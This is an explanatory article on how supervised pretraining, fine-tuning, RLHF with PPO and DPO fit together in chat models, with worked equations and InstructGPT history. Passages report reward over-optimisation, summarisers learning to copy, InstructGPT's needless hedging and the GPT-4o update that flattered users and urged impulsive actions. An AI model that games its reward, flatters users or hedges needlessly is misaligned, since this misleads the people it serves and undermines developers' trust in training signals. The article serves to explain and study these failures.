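# How supervised pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback combine in chat models

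## Three kinds of learning and the stages of training a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that converses with users, answering questions, following instructions and, increasingly, carrying out tasks with tools. It is built around a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

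Developers train a chat model in stages. Most of the computation usually goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has knowledge and writes fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions and may well respond to one with more questions. Later stages turn it into an assistant, and many of them use a numerical rating of an answer, called a reward. When the reward comes from a network trained to predict how people would compare answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard RLHF recipe is supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning (RL). The terms "supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning" come from an older classification of machine learning that only partly fits chat models.

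### The textbook division

Textbooks sort learning methods by the feedback the learner receives. In supervised learning, the learner gets examples that pair an input with the correct output, such as an image of a letter with the letter's name, and a loss function measures how far its guess is from that output. In unsupervised learning, there are no correct outputs, and the learner looks for structure in the data, for instance by grouping customers with similar habits. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and then receives a reward or a punishment. San José State University's lecture notes *Components to be Learned* give the example of a taxi driver who gets no tip after a ride, which is a sign that something went wrong but doesn't identify the mistake.

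Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, use the example of a person looking for mobile-phone reception to explain the difference between a correct answer and a score. The signal indicator shows how strong the reception is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the person has to move around and compare. In a supervised version of the task, someone would tell the person the best spot in each of several neighbourhoods.

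Any supervised task becomes a reinforcement learning task if one treats a small loss as a large reward, although this makes the problem harder for no obvious gain. Barto and Dietterich argue that the reverse conversion is generally impossible, because a score on one attempt does not reveal the best attempt. What people can supply also matters. They can demonstrate a task they do easily, such as reading handwriting. Few people can play master-level chess, but the play can still be scored. Chat models involve both situations. A person can write a good answer to a simple question, and may find it far easier to choose between two long essays than to write a better one.

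### Next-token prediction and its three names

In pretraining the model predicts every token of a document from the tokens before it. The loss, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* explain it, has one term for each token. Written out for a single document x of T tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = -\log P_\theta(x_1) - \log P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_{<2}) - \dots - \log P_\theta(x_T \mid x_{<T})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the documents, usually written 𝔼. At a single position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

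Suppose a document contains the words "water boils at a hundred degrees" and the model has to predict the last word. If it gives "degrees" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training later raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token equals the probability minus one, so it changes from −0.8 to −0.2, and the correction to that score becomes a quarter as large.

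"Degrees" counts as the correct answer only because the author wrote it, and another author might have written "Celsius". If seven in ten documents continue with "degrees", the average loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data, whether or not the frequent continuation is true or helpful.

Researchers call this procedure supervised, unsupervised or self-supervised, but the calculation is the same in each case. It is supervised in that every position has an input (the text so far) and a correct output, and the loss is the ordinary one for classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, all but the smallest have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The procedure is unsupervised in that nobody labels the text, and *Reinforcement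 Mid-Training* (2025) still uses the phrase "unsupervised pre-training". "Self-supervised" is more exact because the labels come from the text itself. A document of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand training examples without any work by an annotator.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers to prompts, keeps the calculation too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, sets the two objectives side by side. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the SFT loss is

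$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The sum now includes only the tokens of the answer, so the model conditions on the prompt but is not trained to predict it. The only other difference between SFT and pretraining is the choice of text.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, the same network is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a chat model, the action can be a whole answer, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces answer y to prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for that answer. The expected reward is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by their probability under the policy.

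In a simplified example, a user asks how long to boil an egg, and only three answers are possible. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reward-based training, and the policy is the copy that this training has changed.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives times for soft and hard eggs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gives one time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
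| Advises the user to look it up | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The reference model's expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, and the policy's is 0.80. Training has raised the expected reward by moving probability towards the better answer.

How far has the policy moved to get there? Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

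With the policy as P and the reference model as Q, the sum is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. Two identical distributions give zero. A policy that moved much further, to probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, would have an expected reward of 0.985, but its divergence from the reference model would be about 0.60, seven times as large. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence, called the KL penalty, from the reward to limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model. There are far too many possible real answers to list, so training programs estimate the expected reward and the divergence from samples.

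KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two columns in the example gives 0.092. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) explains the difference for a student model that learns from a teacher model. Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, so it is large when the student gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution and is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Next-token loss is a special case of forward KL in which the training text serves as the teacher. All the probability is on the token that comes next in the text, so the sum reduces to −log of the student's probability for that token. The KL penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, since it averages over the policy's own answers.

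### The order of the stages

Most developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, then SFT, then some form of reward-based training. Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on more carefully selected or synthetic text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the term has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

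Two open releases, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), follow the usual order of training stages. Both include direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss on pairs of better and worse answers. The largest model in a third open release, K2-Horizon, departs from the usual order.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training |
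|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 100 billion, then 50 billion for long texts | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion | about 100 billion, then a long-text stage | SFT, DPO, RL |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | RL, merging of models, SFT |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training of Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the total for the 7B model. But token counts understate the effort. Ettinger and colleagues report that base-model training of the 32B version took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days on the same cluster, partly because they ran each stage several times with different settings.

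SFT usually precedes RL because a reward can only favour good answers that the model already produces occasionally. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the program samples eight attempts per problem, about 92% of problems yield no success. A pass-or-fail reward then gives all eight attempts the same score, so there is no better answer to favour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, adds that a model may first need some training in format before a program can parse its output.

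The order of these stages is a convention, though. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. The K2 Team used RL to train five separate copies of its midtrained 375B model, each for a different area, such as search or tool use, and combined their weights into a single model. The team applied SFT last, to repair gaps found in tests of the merged model.

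The stages also overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining text includes instructions and worked reasoning, the kind of material once left to SFT. K2-Horizon's includes records of AI agents at work, formatted as chats. This early exposure can improve results after SFT. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with the same SFT, 500 billion tokens of midtraining on software-engineering data raised one Nemotron model's score from 60.7 to 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

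### Two questions for comparing methods

Since stage names cover such different practices, we can describe a training method more reliably by who produced the text that the model trains on and whether the signal is a target token or a score on a whole answer.

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe where the training text comes from. In on-policy training, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* defines it, the model trains on samples of its own output. In off-policy training, it learns to imitate text from an outside source. Pretraining and SFT are normally off-policy, even when another model wrote the text, as is the case for about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data. Strictly, on-policy text comes from the model exactly as it is at that moment, but the RLHF Book points out that work on preference training often extends the term to text from an earlier checkpoint,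 such as the model just after SFT. As training changes the weights, such text no longer reflects what the current model would write.

The kind of signal determines how much the model can learn from each piece of text. Target tokens correct the model at every position, whereas a single score for a whole answer does not show which step went wrong. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, treats the origin of the text and the kind of signal as separate choices. On-policy distillation shows that they are separate, because the student model writes the answer but still gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, from the probabilities of a stronger teacher model.

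| Method | Who produced the text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining, SFT | people or other models | target token |
| Reinforcement learning | the current model | usually a score on the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | the current model | teacher's probabilities at each token |

A denser training signal can greatly reduce the compute needed. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation instead. But distillation requires a better model to learn from, and for the most capable models there may be none.

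It is less clear that the origin of the text itself matters so much. Nie trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used the general-knowledge test MMLU to check for forgetting. A deliberately harsh SFT run, with five passes over the data and a high learning rate (the size of each weight update), lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 44.8% to 42.0% and on MMLU from 43.6% to 36.4%. RL on the model's own answers raised GSM8K accuracy to 47.2% without lowering MMLU accuracy. Nie reads this as evidence that training on a model's own text protects what it already knows. But a gentler SFT run in the same study reached 51.2% on GSM8K, also with no loss on MMLU.

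Piskorz and colleagues varied these factors one at a time. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, using text written by either the teacher or the student. The best average accuracy was 73% after training on the teacher's text and 72% after training on the student's. Forgetting depended on the learning rate. Whichever model had written the text, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Training on the student's own text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of RL. Ordinary comparisons between SFT and RL change the text, the signal and the optimiser settings at once, so a better result after RL is not by itself evidence that the reward was responsible.

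## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning added to a pretrained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for training chat models, which is pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning had already improved models trained by imitation in games, and OpenAI had tried learned rewards on smaller language models.

### From Go to GPT-2

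AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, began as an imitator. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions outside the training set it picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two updates to the weights θ are almost the same:

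$$\text{supervised: } \Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid s) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } \Delta\theta \propto z\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the supervised update, a is the expert's move in position s. In the reinforcement update, a is the network's own move and z is the result of the game. The network learns to repeat its moves from games it won and to avoid those from games it lost.

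AlphaGo's reinforcement learning network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained to imitate human experts. But the finished AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations, and the imitation network suggested more useful moves for that search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because human experts choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a language model's responses in the same way.

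Unlike the winner of a Go game, the quality of a summary can't be determined by a rule. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore learned the reward from people. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Labellers picked the best of four possible continuations of a text, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. An earlier version of the task had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted during training.

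The policy then learned to maximise this modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π_ref is GPT-2 before reinforcement learning, and the second term is the KL penalty for a single answer, with strength β.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the output and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

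For these style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 comparisons did not give clearly better results. In 77% of cases, labellers also preferred the 5,000-comparison model to one trained against a classifier of product reviews instead of human comparisons.

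### What labellers reward

Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 labels, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They skipped greetings and other preamble but mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in the datasets, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. They slightly preferred the trivial method of copying the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries.

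Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence taken from an article is usually true to it. Ziegler and colleagues judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. The labelling instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspect that some labellers also checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The policy had learned to copy because labellers rewarded it, although the researchers had not wanted this.

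Summarization also benefited from online data collection, in which labellers kept comparing the current policy's summaries and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model. The fresh comparisons kept the reward model up to date as the policy's answers changed. Labellers preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. Online collection made no difference for the style tasks. It also complicated the software and made poor labelling hard to catch in time, so the researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

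A programming error showed how closely this kind of training follows its reward. A code change reversed the reward's sign, which alone would normally produce gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward text that people would rate lowest. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

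Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and better labelling. They collected comparisons in batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, which reached 77% between labellers and researchers. They began reinforcement learning with a model already fine-tuned on human summaries. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from the longer summaries written by the models trained with reinforcement learning. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods.

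### The three steps of InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a user might ask. They started from pretrained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers.

| Step | Training prompts | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
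| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | nothing |

Labellers wrote most of the prompts for the first step because users of GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Customers trying out early InstructGPT models supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs no human-written answers because the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them.

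The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of a probability for every token. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, except where labellers declared a tie. For each pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

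Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over all the pairs of answers to a prompt. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. If the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the labeller preferred the other one.

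The reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Each example has an input (a prompt and two answers) and a correct output (the labeller's choice). The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred answer's score is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice minus one, the same form as in next-token prediction. Human judgments therefore enter RLHF as classification labels, and the scores learned from them serve as a reward only when the policy starts to train on them.

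This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so a reward model could add 100 to every score and fit the comparisons equally well. To set a fixed baseline, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also kept all the comparisons from one prompt together in training. When they shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass because the same answer appeared in many pairs.

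Reward models predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test on five groups of labellers, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of people in the group left out. A reward model's score still reflects the preferences of a particular group following particular instructions. During training, these labellers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

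### PPO and the full objective

All three OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which in outline repeats a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts (512 at a time for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each finished answer. A separate value network predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO then updates the policy as AlphaGo did, but with the advantage in place of the game's result. The update raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher reward than predicted and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a lower one.

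PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the policy. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it wrote an answer that scored well. With InstructGPT's clip ratio of 0.2, once training on that batch has raised the probability to 0.12, raising it further does not improve the batch's PPO objective.

The method needs four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network's weights separate from the policy's because updates to shared weights could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. InstructGPT's value network began as a copy of the reward model.

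The full objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximised has a term that the earlier projects lacked:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u)\big]$$

The first expectation is the penalised reward from the GPT-2 experiments, with a fine-tuned GPT-3 as the reference model. The second is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, computed on documents u from GPT-3's original training data. The coefficients were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

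A β of 0.02 lets the policy move considerably away from the reference model on any one answer. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10.5% more likely than the reference model does. The whole answer is then about 22,000 times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to only a 55% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. The coefficient still affected human ratings, which were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with β at 0 or 2.

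### Supervised learning and reward in the same run

The reward model also influenced the supervised stage. SFT began to overfit after one pass over the data, as measured by next-token loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained their SFT models for 16 passes, still by imitation alone, and used reward-model scores to choose the final version. They also used the reward model to choose a prompt for the GPT-3 baseline. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

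Next-token prediction, in turn, continued during reinforcement learning. Without the pretraining term, PPO lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. The researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended. The 175-billion-parameter models obtained these scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
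|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining term restored most of the performance lost with PPO, but not on every benchmark. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the model with the pretraining term scored 15.2. SFT also lowered some scores, so reinforcement learning was not the only source of the alignment tax. The PPO policies started from a separate SFT model, which had trained for only two passes and on a mixture that included 10% pretraining data, so the SFT and PPO columns do not show the same model before and after PPO.

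Ouyang and colleagues also tested a potentially simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, which likewise holds the policy near an earlier model. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even a coefficient 100 times the usual one did not fix the performance losses, and it sharply lowered the reward. The penalty probably failed to fix the losses because it compares the two models only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It does not directly affect how the policy continues a news article or translates French, whereas the pretraining term trains the policy on a broad sample of text.

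### Results and cost

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the specially chosen prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

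These comparisons combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model comes closer to measuring what the last two steps added, but those steps also used rankings for some 33,000 more prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same labelling effort would have achieved if put into more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their summarization work, where high-quality demonstrations were too expensive to collect for the comparison. The InstructGPT results therefore show that the whole procedure works well, but not how much of the gain is due to reinforcement learning itself.

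The added training took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. SFT took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. For some later models, reinforcement learning took a far larger share of the compute.

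The reward also seems to have made the models hedge too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging arises partly because they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may then have learned to score cautious wording highly even where the answer was obvious.

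### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

If a reward model overrates cautious wording, training harder against it produces more cautious wording. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but makes the answers worse by the standard the reward was meant to represent. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained several policies, each with a different KL coefficient, against one of their earlier reward models and asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

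Most projects cannot afford enough human labels to measure the whole curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against them. Because the gold model could score any number of answers, they could track both the proxy and gold scores throughout optimisation.

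They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

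Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have true scores only 1 point above average, on average, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise. This would slow the gains, but as Gao and colleagues point out, it would never make the true score fall. The observed fall implies another kind of error, such as a reward model giving high scores to bad answers of a kind absent from its training data.

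The same experiments cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. In PPO runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the poor ratings InstructGPT received when trained without a penalty, because all the InstructGPT runs had a fixed length, and removing the penalty would let the policy move further in that time, possibly past the point where the gold score peaks.

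How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data supports the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

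If K is smaller than log M, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further cannot increase the true gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable gain slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of M. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter.

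In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels and best-of-n sampling, the square-root law explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They tested the law with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled answers, but not yet with human preferences or a full run of policy training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports curves of the same form for methods that train directly on preference pairs, so dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

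### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

Over-optimisation can also amplify a real bias in human judgment. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or feels even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

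Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 40% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. To find the best policy under a KL penalty, divide that gap by the KL coefficient, take the exponential, and multiply the odds of agreement by the result. The model would then agree in 52% of answers with a coefficient of 1, and in 83% with a coefficient of 0.25. A weak KL penalty can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Real training stops short of this optimum, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effect and are not a forecast. The effect would be small if the model almost never agreed with the claim before this training.

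OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's account describes a training process with the same outline as InstructGPT's, but with a reward that combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the shift towards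 sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the signals.

Adding a second reward signal can change which answer gets the higher reward, even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone. If the two signals count equally, however, the flattering answer averages 0.75 and the frank one 0.60, so reinforcement learning will make flattery more common.

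OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and none of the evaluations that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers more highly in training, they will do the same in a trial.

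OpenAI said in a first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

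## Direct preference optimization: the same goal without a reinforcement learning loop

The sycophancy calculation in the previous section multiplied the odds of an answer by an exponential of its reward advantage to find the best policy under a KL penalty. That rule is a special case of a general formula, which can also be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this second form to train a model on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. The method, DPO, has the same objective as RLHF but uses no sampling during training and no separate reward model.

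### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

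The denominator now holds one weight for each answer. Dividing the weights by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution, π*:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

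Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to about 2.15. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the fourth column of the table.

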